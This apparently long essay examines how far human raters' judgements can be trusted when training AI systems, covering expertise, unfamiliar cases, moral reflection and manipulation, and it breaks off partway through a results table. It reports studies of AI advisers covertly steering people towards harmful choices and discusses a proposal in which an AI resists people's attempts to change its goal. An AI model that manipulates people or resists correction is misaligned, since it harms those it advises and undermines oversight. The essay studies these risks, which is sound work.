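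More people agreed with Parfit when the researchers explicitly asked them to consider the long-term consequences. Agreement also rose when the question was about an animal species, when extinction involved less direct harm to people already alive, and when survival would have led to a utopian future. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the immediate death and suffering.

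Only the prompt about long-term consequences asks people to think further about the same catastrophe. The other versions change the facts. Losing a utopia is worse than losing an ordinary future, so people can answer those versions differently without contradicting themselves. The prompt may remind people of something they had overlooked, or it may hint at the answer the researchers wanted. A comparison group given an equally long prompt about the victims' suffering would help show which. If both prompts changed people's answers, those answers would depend heavily on what the researchers had just mentioned.

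A team that asks raters to "reflect carefully" on a question like this therefore also chooses what they reflect on. Whether the question has a correct answer is a separate issue.

### When experience makes a judgement reliable

Experience helps with some judgements, and in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out which ones. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors in judgement, while Klein studied experts such as fire commanders, who often act on the first option that comes to mind and get it right. Kahneman and Klein agreed that the environment has to be regular enough to provide valid cues, and that the person needs enough practice, with rapid and clear feedback, to learn them.

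Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Interviewers who went through past cases with them identified the signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because the price of a share already reflects any public information that would predict its future price.

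Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was spreading the disease himself and making his predictions come true.

Expertise is narrower than a job title suggests. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise* and consider it the rule. It is especially dangerous because people can't easily tell where their own skill ends. Their confidence depends largely on how consistent the information is, so they can be very confident in a judgement based on weak but consistent evidence.

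The two conditions explain why philosophers do no better with trolley cases. They have had plenty of practice, but they never get feedback showing that they were wrong. The conditions also suggest that the same rater will be reliable on some AI outputs and unreliable on others.

Code behaves in fairly regular ways, and programmers get quick feedback when a program crashes, so an experienced programmer should be good at spotting the mistakes that cause crashes. But a security hole may go unnoticed for years, so the same programmer has had much less chance to learn what one looks like. Length adds to the problem, because a rater who can check 50 lines by following each step may judge 5,000 lines by their comments and layout, which are only loosely related to whether the program works.

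Specialists also get better feedback on some kinds of advice than others. A doctor soon learns whether an antibiotic cleared an infection, but rarely whether advice about diet prevented a heart attack 20 years later. A rater with no medical training has neither kind of feedback and may judge the reply by how clear and assured it sounds. But most adults have some practice relevant to judging the reply to the nervous presenter, because they have comforted friends and seen whether it helped.

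Raters have had no chance to practise on novel moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to copy a mind and then delete the copy. They rely on intuitions formed from other cases, and nobody can tell them afterwards whether those intuitions were right for the new one.

Raters rarely learn whether their judgements were correct. A rater who prefers program A usually doesn't find out if it fails. Some projects tell raters how often they agree with their colleagues, but if those colleagues overrate programs with neat comments, a newcomer will learn to do the same, and the newcomer's rising agreement score will look like growing skill.

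A statistical model of a judge can do better than the judge. Kahneman and Klein describe a study by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians used personality-test scores to decide whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a model of each clinician's decisions, and on new cases the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians, because they applied the same policy without the random variation. A reward model could improve on its raters in the same way. But Goldberg's new patients had taken the same test as the old ones. When the cases are of a different kind, the raters' policy may be wrong, and a model that applies it consistently would repeat the error.

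### Where people cope well with the unfamiliar

People can cope with some inputs outside their experience, most clearly in vision. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, compared how well people and three well-known image-recognition networks identified objects in pictures degraded in 12 ways, such as by adding noise or reducing the contrast. People did better than the networks on nearly all of them. Networks trained on one kind of distortion beat people on that kind but did very badly on others. Even training on black and white specks did not prepare a network for another kind of random noise.

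When Geirhos and colleagues tested 52 models on 17 sets of unusual images in 2021, the best models now outperformed people on most of the sets. Many of the strongest had trained on far more pictures than the networks of 2018, and developers have since used much larger training sets, so we can't assume that people still have the advantage. However, the people saw each picture only briefly and might have done better with more time. Models and people still tended to make mistakes on different pictures.

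The experiments' findings about people still hold. People can recognise a bicycle through a kind of noise they have never seen before, presumably because the outline is still visible and they have had a lifetime of practice with outlines. Relying on familiar cues does not protect them against images altered to mislead people, because the cues themselves may be false.

Explicit reasoning can help people judge cases even further from their experience. Kahneman and Klein discuss a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think that the ball costs 10 cents, and about half of students at top American universities give that answer. Simple arithmetic shows that it is wrong, because the bat would then cost $1.10 by itself. The ball costs 5 cents. People can check this without knowing what bats and balls usually cost,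 and physicists use longer chains of similar reasoning to calculate what happens inside stars.

People may know the right method and still not use it. In their first study together, Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked researchers, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how large a sample they would use in various experiments. The researchers relied on intuition instead of rules they certainly knew, and they chose badly. Kahneman and Tversky recommended calculating the sample size instead.

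People can reason well about unfamiliar cases when they can check the steps. A rater who can't feel the difference between 2,000 and 200,000 deaths can still divide one by the other, and a rater who can't take in a long program can still run it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's philosophers had time to think, but they couldn't have calculated whether pushing the man was wrong. The practical advice is to separate the parts of an unfamiliar judgement that raters can check from the parts they can't, and to rely on intuition only for the parts they can't check.

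### A test that groups cases by familiarity

A team can sort items by how familiar they are to its raters, then compare performance across the groups to find out where the raters become unreliable. It should sort the items before anyone rates them, for example by asking raters how often they have worked with each programming language or medical condition. Raters asked afterwards may say an item felt familiar because the reply was fluent, even when its subject is unfamiliar to them.

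Each group needs some items with known answers. The team can take two correct programs and plant a bug in one, or change a dose in a piece of medical advice. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, so the team should also include mistakes that were discovered only after someone had used the output. It then repeats some items without telling the raters and asks them to estimate how likely each of their choices is to be correct.

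Suppose that programmers compare 200 pairs with known answers in each of three groups, with these results:

| Group | Correct | Same choice on repeat | Average confidence | Settled mistakes (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 88% | 86% | 85% | 5% |
| Partly familiar | 80% | 82% | 84% | 12.5% |
| Unfamiliar | 65% | 80% | 82% | 31% |

The error rate nearly triples on unfamiliar code, from 12 to 35 per cent. With 200 pairs in each group, the margin of error on that 23-point rise is about 8 points, or somewhat more if a few raters supplied most of the answers. Consistency on the repeats falls by only six points and confidence by three, so the team would think unfamiliar code was barely a problem if it looked only at the repeats.

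The last column separates random slips from mistakes that raters would make again. Make the same assumptions about slips as before, with *p* again the chance of a slip. If the settled choice is wrong on a share *w* of pairs, then:

P(wrong) = w(1 − p) + (1 − w)p

For the unfamiliar group, 80 per cent agreement on repeats again gives *p* = 0.113, and setting the error rate to 0.35 gives *w* = 0.31. For the familiar group, *p* is 0.076 and *w* is only 0.05.

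The two groups therefore need different remedies. If raters share the same settled choices, a majority vote of three cuts the error rate from 12 to about 7 per cent on familiar code, but only from 35 to 32 per cent on unfamiliar code, where most mistakes are settled and therefore shared. For unfamiliar code, the team would do better to find raters who know that kind of code, or to have the raters run tests on it.

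The team can't use raters' confidence to decide which items to send elsewhere. Raters were 85 per cent sure and 88 per cent correct on familiar pairs, but 82 per cent sure and 65 per cent correct on unfamiliar ones. A "can't tell" button will help only if raters press it more often on the kinds of items they more often get wrong. The team can check this with the same data.

The unfamiliar code may be harder for everyone. To check, the team can recruit two kinds of specialist, such as web developers and database engineers, and give both groups the same items. If each group does worse on the other's code, familiarity is the likely cause. If both do badly on the database code, that code is hard, and replacing the web developers won't solve the problem.

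Moral questions have no answer key, so the team can't measure how often raters get them wrong. It can still compare consistency across the groups, swap the order of related cases, and vary the number of people affected. If order affects judgements about deleting a copied mind much more than judgements about breaking a promise, these raters' answers about copied minds are less stable. The team shouldn't treat steady answers as evidence that the raters are right, because the programmers in the example were almost as steady on the code they misjudged.

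## Deciding what counts as correct when people have no settled view

A team that plants a bug in a program knows the right answer when it asks people whether the program has a bug, but it has no such answer to a question about deleting a copied mind. It has to say what a correct answer would be before it can call anyone's answer mistaken. The AI-safety writer Wei Dai argued in 2018 that people may have no sensible answer to many questions of this kind, and that helpful AI systems could make such questions much more common.

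### Wei Dai's argument

Machine-learning systems often fail under distribution shift, and Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be different. People formed their moral instincts in a narrow range of situations. He suggested that their value judgements may be essentially random outside that range, and that it would be a mistake to treat a random judgement as what someone really wants.

Dai asked readers to imagine playing a game on a very powerful computer and discovering that it has accidentally evolved a species of seemingly sentient creatures. Is it acceptable to shut the game down? Does saving it first make a difference, even if the player never intends to load the save? What if the player can't save the game but could regenerate the same creatures from a random seed, or if identical copies are already running elsewhere in the galaxy? Dai also asked whether the player owes the creatures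 a happier life than they would have otherwise. Keeping the game running is not a safe default, because if the creatures don't matter, the player is wasting a computer that could be doing something valuable.

Dai worried that even an AI that sincerely tries to help could put people in situations like these. It could give them so much power, so quickly, that their moral thinking doesn't keep up, or invent entertainments that part of their mind can't resist. In looking for whatever people want most, it would in effect be searching for inputs that make their desires go wrong. Someone who asked it for help with a moral question might also get a false but extremely persuasive argument. Dai accepted that new technology would cause some of these problems even without AI. He thought AI would make them worse by speeding up invention more than it speeds up our understanding of how to handle the inventions.

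AI will plausibly create unfamiliar situations, but the claim that human values break down in them needs more support. Dai offered an analogy and a thought experiment, not data. The order effects in moral philosophers' judgements fit his view, but they were found with only a few kinds of dilemma. Several people who discussed his argument with him thought it was weaker than it looked.

### What the comparison with machine learning adds

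The alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepted that people behave badly on some inputs, and he thought deliberating correctly was much harder than manipulating someone's values. But he asked what the analogy between people and machine-learning systems added to these points, since the remedies for security holes in such a system look quite different from anything that would help a person.

Dai replied that the comparison had changed his estimate of how much goes wrong. He used to think of human failings as something like software bugs, which cause trouble in rare cases. He now expected people to behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define range of cases, and badly outside it. If he is right, a team would have to check every new kind of case before relying on anyone's judgement of it, rather than collect the exceptions and write a rule for each, as it could if failings were rare.

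The analogy can't establish which of these is true, and part of it fits badly. The altered images that fool a neural network are usually very close to ordinary ones, as the AI-safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out to Dai, whereas the game is far from anything a person has encountered. Distribution shift is a better comparison. But people can recognise objects through kinds of visual noise they have never seen, so the region can't be small for every human ability. A team would have to find out whether it is small for moral judgement, for example by grouping cases by familiarity.

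### Reasoning and instinct as checks on each other

Shah expected people's quick value judgements to be horribly wrong outside their usual environment. He was less pessimistic about explicit reasoning, because people can think about what they know and should be able to notice when a case is strange. Most readers of the game example probably notice that it is strange.

Dai answered that noticing the confusion isn't enough to know what to do about it. Reasoning and intuition can also be wrong in the same direction, as when someone badly wants a conclusion to be true, or a person can be so confident in one that it overrides the other. He thought explicit reasoning might eventually reach the right answer, but perhaps only for the small fraction of people who are especially good at it. Shah agreed on balance, but was still somewhat reassured by how well human reasoning has worked in environments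 very different from those in which people evolved.

Much of that success comes from subjects such as engineering, where people get feedback that they lack on novel moral questions. Reasoning may well help the player find out whether the creatures have memories or feel anything like pain, but its past success gives much less reason to trust the moral verdict the player then reaches.

Vladimir Slepnev, another participant, thought the opposite of Dai, that reflection was the unsafe part and low-level instincts were the safety check. His example was a person whose grand theory of society requires killing a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, but who instinctively feels that killing so many people is wrong. Dai replied that instincts can't be trusted outside the range of cases that formed them, and introduced the game in that reply. He later added that reflection and instinct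 should check each other.

Their examples are different enough that both can be right. Slepnev's theory is new, but the act it recommends is killing people, and long experience has shaped human instincts about that. A long argument for such an act probably contains a mistake. In the game, the act itself is new, so a player's feeling nothing when closing the window is little evidence about whether closing it is wrong.

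### Whether values can be wrong about themselves

One commenter raised a further objection, asking what a person's values could be wrong about if those values are themselves the standard. An image classifier, by contrast, is wrong when it labels a cat as a dog, because people know what is in the picture. The commenter expected to feel indifferent between two completely alien situations rather than to rank them at random.

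Dai admitted that he had no formal answer, but he thought some values are less arbitrary than others. A value that someone learned in childhood, or can support with a deep philosophical reason, seems more truly theirs than one that appeared because a cosmic ray hit their brain. He thought a random extrapolation was more like the cosmic ray. He also conceded that values may apply to a person's mental picture of a situation rather than to the situation itself, in which case the person can't evaluate a situation too alien to picture.

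After that concession, some of the failures Dai feared look like missing values, and others look like ordinary values applied to a false picture of the situation, as when a player thinks of the creatures as cartoon characters. People can correct a false picture, find contradictions in their own views, or disown a view after thinking about it, all without settling whether morality is objective. But if two players know all the same facts, are perfectly consistent, stand by their answers, and still disagree about the game, nothing in Dai's replies shows that either is mistaken. I think the commenter's objection stands on this point.

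People may recognise that their values misfired only after the harm is done, as when a gambler sees the mistake the morning after losing the money. Another commenter overlooked this in arguing that if people can never identify the cases in which their values misfire, nobody can solve the problem, and if they can identify them, their complete values were never at risk.

### Four standards applied to one case

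Suppose Maya finds the creatures in her game. She needs the computer for something else, so she asks an AI system to save the game, which she plans never to load again. The system has to work out whether this is acceptable by her own values, and it could use at least four standards.

The simplest standard is her *present answer*. Maya says it's fine, because saving a game destroys nothing. This answer is easy to collect, respects her as the person making the decision, and is what a rating project would normally record. But it may depend on the word "save", which sounds like a rescue. If the system had asked about stopping the creatures' lives for good, she might have hesitated.

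Her *answer after reflection* could be different. Over the next week, Maya realises that a save nobody ever loads is no better for the creatures than deletion. She thinks deleting creatures whose lives are going well would be wrong, so she decides that her plan is wrong too, unless the creatures are mostly suffering.

The standard could also be the *answer of an idealised person*, here Maya in better conditions for thinking. Dai's version is an exact software copy of a human brain, living with other people in a safe, familiar virtual environment where nobody can manipulate it. Nobody can build this, so the AI system would have to predict what the copy would conclude. The game makes the prediction particularly awkward, because the idealised Maya would be a program that somebody could save and never load. She might understand something about the creatures that the real Maya had missed, or she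 might just be favouring other programs. Christiano mentioned related worries that an idealised person might act differently after concluding that they live in a simulation, and that they might favour themselves over the real person they represent.

Finally, the system could conclude that there is *no answer yet*. It would then look for an action that keeps the question open, such as saving the game, protecting the file and raising the matter again later.

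| Standard | Verdict on saving and never loading | What the AI system does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present answer | Acceptable | Saves the game and treats the matter as closed | Maya may not have understood the question |
| Answer after reflection | Wrong, unless the creatures mostly suffer | Looks for another computer, or finds out how the creatures are faring | Another week of thought might change the answer again |
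| Idealised person | Probably wrong, but only as a prediction | Acts on its best guess about the copy's conclusion | Nobody can check the guess |
| No answer yet | None | Saves the game, protects the file and returns to the question | Waiting uses resources and can become permanent |

Two of the standards support pressing the same button tonight, though for different reasons. They support different choices a year later, when the disk is full. Maya's present answer gives her no evident reason to keep the file, but if the question is still open, deleting the file would settle it by accident.

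Dai suggested defining an AI system's ultimate goal by what idealised people would conclude. The system would treat real people's judgements as evidence about those conclusions, and could stop relying on them if real people became corrupted. Dai accepted that such a system should resist real people's attempts to change its ultimate goal, since they might already be corrupted. But if its picture of the idealised person were wrong, it would also resist attempts to correct that picture. It would also have to decide whether Maya had changed her mind for a good reason or had been led astray, and it couldn't tell which from her behaviour alone.

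### Where reflection starts and what comes next

Maya's reflection began with what the creatures experience. One participant in the original discussion began instead with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's principle that destroying a mind is wrong because it destroys knowledge and perspectives that nobody can replace. By this principle, saving the game is acceptable as long as there is some chance that somebody will resume it, and identical copies are expendable if the resources are needed elsewhere.

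Dai objected with a case of two isolated computers, each containing one creature. One creature can earn a small reward by pressing a button that blows up the other computer. It never had access to the other creature's knowledge, so the principle gives it no reason not to press the button. The participant answered that the principle was meant for realistic cases and didn't have to cover every imaginable one. Dai still thought the creatures' experiences had to count, though he said he was really unsure about all of it.

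Two people can hear each other's arguments and barely change their views. The principle a person starts with may affect whether a later counterexample seems decisive or contrived. If so, two people could consider the same arguments in a different order and end up with different values, each satisfied that they had thought the matter through.

The usual method of moral reflection, which philosophers call *reflective equilibrium*, is to go back and forth between general principles and judgements about particular cases, adjusting both until they fit together. Freivogel (2023) simulated this process on a computer in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* and found that it increased agreement but did not produce a single result. In the model in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023), every individual was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but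 getting the community to converge on a small number of equilibria was surprisingly hard. These findings are compatible, because people can move closer together and still hold many different views. Both come from formal models, so they show what can happen to reasoners who follow certain rules. Experiments would be needed to find out how much real people's conclusions depend on the route their reflection takes.

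A team could run a simple test with 400 people considering Maya's plan. Half would first read the argument about lost knowledge, and half would first read the argument about the creatures' experiences. Everyone would then read the other argument, and they would judge the plan after each one.

| Group | Call the plan acceptable after one argument | After both arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge argument first | 70% | 58% |
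| Experience argument first | 30% | 42% |

The 40-point gap after one argument is expected because the groups had read different arguments. Once both groups have read both arguments, a 16-point gap remains, with a margin of error of about 10 points. If the groups were alike to begin with, at least 16 per cent of people would have given a different final answer had they read the arguments in the other order.

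The team can then add more arguments, again in random order, and track the gap. If it shrinks to almost nothing, the starting point matters little for this question, though everyone might share the same blind spot. If it levels off at 10 or 15 points, some of these people have no single "answer after reflection", and the team should record which route each person took.

### What an idealised person might not know

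Shah had a different doubt about idealised judgement. He said he would often trust real people in a difficult situation more than idealised people thinking about it from a safe distance. He mentioned the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had considered waterboarding an acceptable way to interrogate prisoners. Hitchens accepted an offer to be waterboarded himself and quickly changed his mind. He must already have known it was very unpleasant, yet he seems to have learned something from the experience that descriptions hadn't taught him.

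Christiano and Dai replied that idealised people don't have to remain inexperienced. The safe environment is meant to let them have new experiences when they are ready, and if they decide that they need to be waterboarded to judge it properly, they can arrange it. Shah accepted this and withdrew the objection, but pointed out that an idealised person might prefer to avoid the experience, even when it matters for deciding what should happen to somebody else.

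Experience doesn't always improve a person's judgement. Someone who is waterboarded learns how bad it is for the prisoner, but not whether the interrogation yields useful information. The experience may also be so vivid that they can no longer weigh anything against it. Other experiences, such as taking a powerful drug, might win over nearly everyone who tries them, and we would have to decide whether those people had discovered something or lost their judgement.

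So somebody has to choose which experiences the idealised Maya gets, and in what order. If the real Maya chooses, her present mistakes will influence the result. The idealised Maya can't choose, because we don't know who she is until someone has specified those experiences. The choice matters less for questions where every reasonable version of her would agree. For instance, it is hard to think of a reasonable version who would approve of tormenting the creatures for fun, so an AI system could rule that out without knowing what any of them would say about the save file.

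### The reversal test

Even a question nobody has considered before usually comes with a default. Maya's game is already running, and she may feel it should continue partly for that reason. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) define *status quo bias* as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the current state of affairs, and they propose a way to detect it.

Bostrom and Ord's evidence includes a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Everyone chose between six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with the reliable supply, 60.2 per cent chose to keep what they had, and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group was getting. In the group with the unreliable supply, 58.3 per cent chose to keep that, and only 5.8 per cent chose the reliable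 one. Some customers may have had good reasons to keep their existing service, such as having already bought equipment to cope with power cuts. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that any single study is easy to explain in another way, and rely on the larger body of research.

The *reversal test* applies to anything that can go up or down by degrees. If people think an increase would make things worse overall, we ask whether a decrease would too. If they say yes, they are claiming that the present level is better than any level near it. Usually only a few of the many possible levels have this property, so it would be a coincidence if the present one did. They therefore need to explain why it does, and if they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

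Bostrom and Ord's main example is a safe, affordable treatment that raises human intelligence. Many people expect its effects on society to be bad, but hardly anyone thinks society would benefit if everyone became slightly less intelligent. Bostrom and Ord consider several reasons that could justify opposing both an increase and a decrease. Evolution may already have produced the best level, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. The disruption of changing may outweigh the benefit, which is why they see no case for making everyone four inches taller when buildings and vehicles suit people of the present height. The possible losses may outweigh the possible gains. Or our duty may be only to benefit people who will exist anyway, not to replace them with different people whose lives would be better. They argue that none of these reasons holds for intelligence.

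They also describe a *double reversal test*. In it, a poison in the water supply is about to cause mild brain damage, and a permanent treatment would raise intelligence by just enough to cancel out the damage. Most people would take the treatment. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so everyone will become more intelligent than they were at the beginning. If people would not add more poison to prevent this, they seem to accept the higher level of intelligence. In that case, Bostrom and Ord see a strong case for using the treatment even where there was never any poison.

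The story is persuasive, but perhaps for more than one reason. People may refuse to add the poison because they object to poisoning a water supply, regardless of its effect on intelligence. Bostrom and Ord set such objections aside because they are asking only about consequences, but respondents may not be able to do the same. They also infer that if the test changes someone's judgement, status quo bias affected the earlier one. That inference is hasty when the test itself introduces a vivid new story. A team could check it by replacing the poison with something less dramatic, such as a treatment that people would have to keep taking to hold their intelligence down.

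Maya can apply the simple test to the number of copies of her game. She thinks it would be wrong to stop the one running copy, but she sees no good in starting a second. The test requires her to explain why one is the right number. She might answer that ending a life harms somebody, whereas nobody suffers from never having existed. That gives her a principle she can try out on other cases. If her only reason is that one copy happens to be running already, her answer depends on an accident.

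The same approach works for settings in an AI system. Suppose a chatbot refuses 5 per cent of medical questions, 70 per cent of raters say that refusing more would make it worse, and 65 per cent say that refusing fewer would. At least 35 per cent must have rejected both changes. They could be right, because the developer may have tuned the rate carefully. To test whether the current setting is influencing them, the team can adapt another experiment that Bostrom and Ord describe, in which people chose how to invest an inheritance. An investment became much more popular when people were told that much of the money was already in it. The team can show new raters the same range of refusal rates, telling some that the current rate is 3 per cent and others that it is 7 per cent, and telling everyone afterwards that these rates were hypothetical. If each group prefers the rate it was told is current,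 the raters' preferences aren't independent evidence about which rate is best.

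## Testing judgement against deliberate manipulation

If telling raters that a chatbot currently refuses 3 per cent of medical questions makes them prefer a low refusal rate, a company that wants fewer refusals can get that answer by mentioning the figure. The earlier tests average such effects over many items, but someone trying to mislead raters can look for the wording, order or argument that works best on a particular question. A small average effect therefore doesn't show that raters are safe from deliberate manipulation.

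*Manipulation* is influence that works by exploiting weaknesses in judgement rather than by giving good reasons. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) similarly describe persuasion as open guidance through logical arguments and ethical appeals, and manipulation as covert influence that serves a hidden aim. A doctor who explains why an antibiotic won't cure a cold is persuading the patient, while a salesman who invents a deadline is manipulating the customer.

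An AI system that makes 37 factual claims to an undecided voter in 15 minutes is harder to classify. The claims may all be true and relevant, and the system may be open about its goal. But the voter can't check 37 claims in that time, and may assume that a side with so many claims must be right. If the voter would have been equally convinced had some of the claims been false, the claims persuaded by their number and not as evidence, even if they were all true.

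### Steering choices in simple games

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, automated the search for weaknesses. They recorded people doing a simple task and trained a neural network to predict each person's next choice from their earlier choices and results. They then trained a second system, the adversary, to steer the network's choices towards a target while keeping to the rules of each task. They used the network for this because training the adversary on real people would have taken far too long. Finally, they tested the adversary on new volunteers.

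In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and earned a cent whenever a smiling face appeared. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would give a reward, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task. It tried to make people prefer one square, the target, and the 157 participants chose the target 70 per cent of the time. The adversary tended to assign rewards to the target when the person was about to choose it, and to use up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose it.

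The participants may have reasoned well. Suppose someone chooses the target 70 times out of 100 and collects all 25 of its rewards, but never finds a reward on the other square. In their experience, the target gives a reward 36 per cent of the time and the other square never does, so they are right to prefer the target. The adversary controlled which evidence they saw, so thinking harder about it would not have helped.

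The attack depended on an accurate model of people. An adversary trained on human data steered the simulated people to the target 76 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for one trained against a standard learning algorithm.

The second task is closer to rating work. People pressed the space bar whenever a common symbol appeared and held back for a rare one, which made up 10 per cent of the 350 trials. The adversary controlled only when the rare symbols appeared, and it received no information about how the person was doing. It put more of them towards the end, when people were more likely to press by mistake. With this ordering, people made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. Two extra errors in 350 trials is a small effect, but a rater who has clicked "harmless" hundreds of times before seeing a dangerous request faces the same difficulty.

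The third task was a ten-round investment game. In each round, a person received 20 units and could send some to a partner. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the partner chose how much to return. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible as the partner returned a lot at first, then sharply less once people trusted it, and nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random.

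Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary to equalise the two players' earnings, and it left a smaller gap than the random partner or the greedy one. For example, if someone invested 10 units, the adversary returned about a third of the 30 it received, so both players ended the round with 20. The same method can therefore steer people towards a fair result.

Raters' work differs from these games in ways that could make an attack harder or easier. The games offered only a few possible actions, and the researchers had records of hundreds of people doing the same task. Predicting how someone will judge two long replies is much harder. An adversary may also push people into situations its model of them wasn't trained on, where its predictions will be poor. On the other hand, a large rating platform may hold far more data than the records of 484 people used to build the first adversary,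 and a system that writes text can change much more than the timing of a reward. The experiments show that a machine can learn to steer people, but not how far it could shift a rating.

### Images altered to mislead

Small changes to an image, designed using a neural network, can make that network mistake a panda for a gibbon, although people still see a panda. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether such changes could affect people who had very little time to look. They altered pictures to mislead ten networks at once, then showed each picture to people for about a fifteenth of a second and asked them, for example, whether it showed a cat or a dog.

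The 38 participants made more mistakes with these pictures than when the researchers turned the same pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the image, so a general loss of image quality can't easily explain the result. In another condition, both answers were wrong. For example, people might see an aeroplane altered so that the networks would classify it as a dog, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". More than half the time, they chose the animal the researchers intended. But Elsayed and colleagues report that the changes generally didn't fool people who could look for as long as they liked.

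Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that the altered pictures raised the error rate in brief viewing by 4 to 9 percentage points, apparently in the same 38 people. The researchers then ran new experiments with smaller changes and no time limit. People saw two versions of the same picture, such as an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and had to say which looked more like a cat.

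With the smallest changes, which moved no colour value by more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255, people picked the intended version 52 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A neural network that was not used to make the pictures picked it 85.3 per cent of the time. When people had to say what a single picture showed, they made relatively few mistakes even with changes eight times as large.

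A 2-point shift is far too small to matter for most individual judgements, but a majority vote can magnify it, as it can any shared bias. If each of 1,001 independent raters had a 52 per cent chance of choosing the altered version, a majority would choose it about 90 per cent of the time. The shift could therefore decide a close vote between two nearly identical pictures, but even a slightly stronger reason to prefer the other picture would cancel the effect.

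Other changes can have large effects. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, designed image changes using networks trained to resist the usual misleading images. At the largest size of change they focused on, about 90 per cent of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers tried to make people see a particular animal, people named it 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by chance.

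If colour values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the limit allows a typical change of about 8 per cent of the full range at every point. The limits in the omelette experiment ranged from under 1 per cent to about 6 per cent, so the largest changes there were not much smaller. The network also matters, because changes of the same size had little effect on people when they were designed with an ordinary network. Changes designed with the resistant networks can add recognisable parts of another animal, and someone who then names that animal isn't clearly wrong. When people have unlimited time, it is hard to tell whether the alteration has fooled them or changed what the picture shows.

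An experiment's choice of images and answer options can also make people's judgements look more like those of neural networks than they are. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement between people and networks on misleading images fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for these choices. Subtle image changes therefore seem a less serious threat to a rating project than a confusing rating screen or an adviser that argues with raters.

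### Deceptive interfaces and nudges

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, define dark patterns as user interfaces whose designers knowingly confuse people, make it hard for them to express what they want, or manipulate them into acting. They tested such designs on large samples that Strahilevitz (2022), in slides with the same title, describes as representative of American adult internet users. The researchers offered participants identity theft protection, which participants believed they would have to pay for, but never charged them.

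The University of Chicago Law School reports that people who saw a mild dark pattern were more than twice as likely to sign up as people who saw an ordinary screen. An aggressive one made them slightly less than four times as likely by that account, and slightly more than four times as likely according to the school's *Dark Patterns*. The mild version also provoked less anger than the aggressive one. A company that relied on complaints to find its deceptive screens would therefore tend to miss the mild ones, even though they work.

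Many of the people who signed up did so by accident, so their clicks don't show that they thought the service was worth buying. A rating interface can record false preferences in the same way if one button is much easier to find than another. The team can check for this by asking raters afterwards what they meant to choose.

Interfaces can also influence people without deceiving them. A *nudge* changes how a choice is presented but not the options or their costs, for example by listing the healthy meal first. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues pooled over 440 results from more than 200 studies, according to *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*. They found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations and concluded that nudging works and is widely applicable.

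But published studies are not a fair sample of all studies. If 20 teams test a useless nudge and only the one with a lucky result publishes it, the nudge will appear to work. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data, corrected for this bias, and found no remaining evidence that nudges work. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also rejected the optimistic reading.

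Results from outside universities support the same conclusion. *The Power and Peril of Precise vs. Round Health Message Interventions* cites a comparison in which nudges had an average effect of 8.7 per cent in studies published in academic journals and 1.4 per cent in trials by organisations that specialise in applying them. The correction doesn't prove that every nudge fails, because an average over many different methods can hide a few that work.

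The weak evidence for nudges is compatible with the large effects of dark patterns, because a nudge leaves it easy to choose something else, while a dark pattern may hide the other choice or make people misunderstand what they are choosing. Strahilevitz also describes an experiment whose plan he and Luguri registered in advance, which makes it harder to report only the favourable results. A team should worry more about a screen that makes it hard for raters to give the answer they intend than about a slightly more prominent button.

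### Advisers with a hidden aim

An AI adviser can respond to each person's doubts, which a fixed screen can't do. Sabour and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment with 233 people, using GPT-4o, a model now several generations old. Each person considered three invented situations. Some were about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and others about personal troubles, such as a quarrel with a close friend. For each situation, the researchers designed one option to be best and three to be harmful. People rated the four options, talked to the adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

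A neutral adviser tried to help. A second adviser had the hidden aim of steering people towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same aim and a list of manipulation strategies from psychology.

| Adviser | Switched to a harmful option (purchases) | Switched to a harmful option (personal) | Switched to the best option (purchases) | Switched to the best option (personal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
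| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% | 31.7% | 28.2% |
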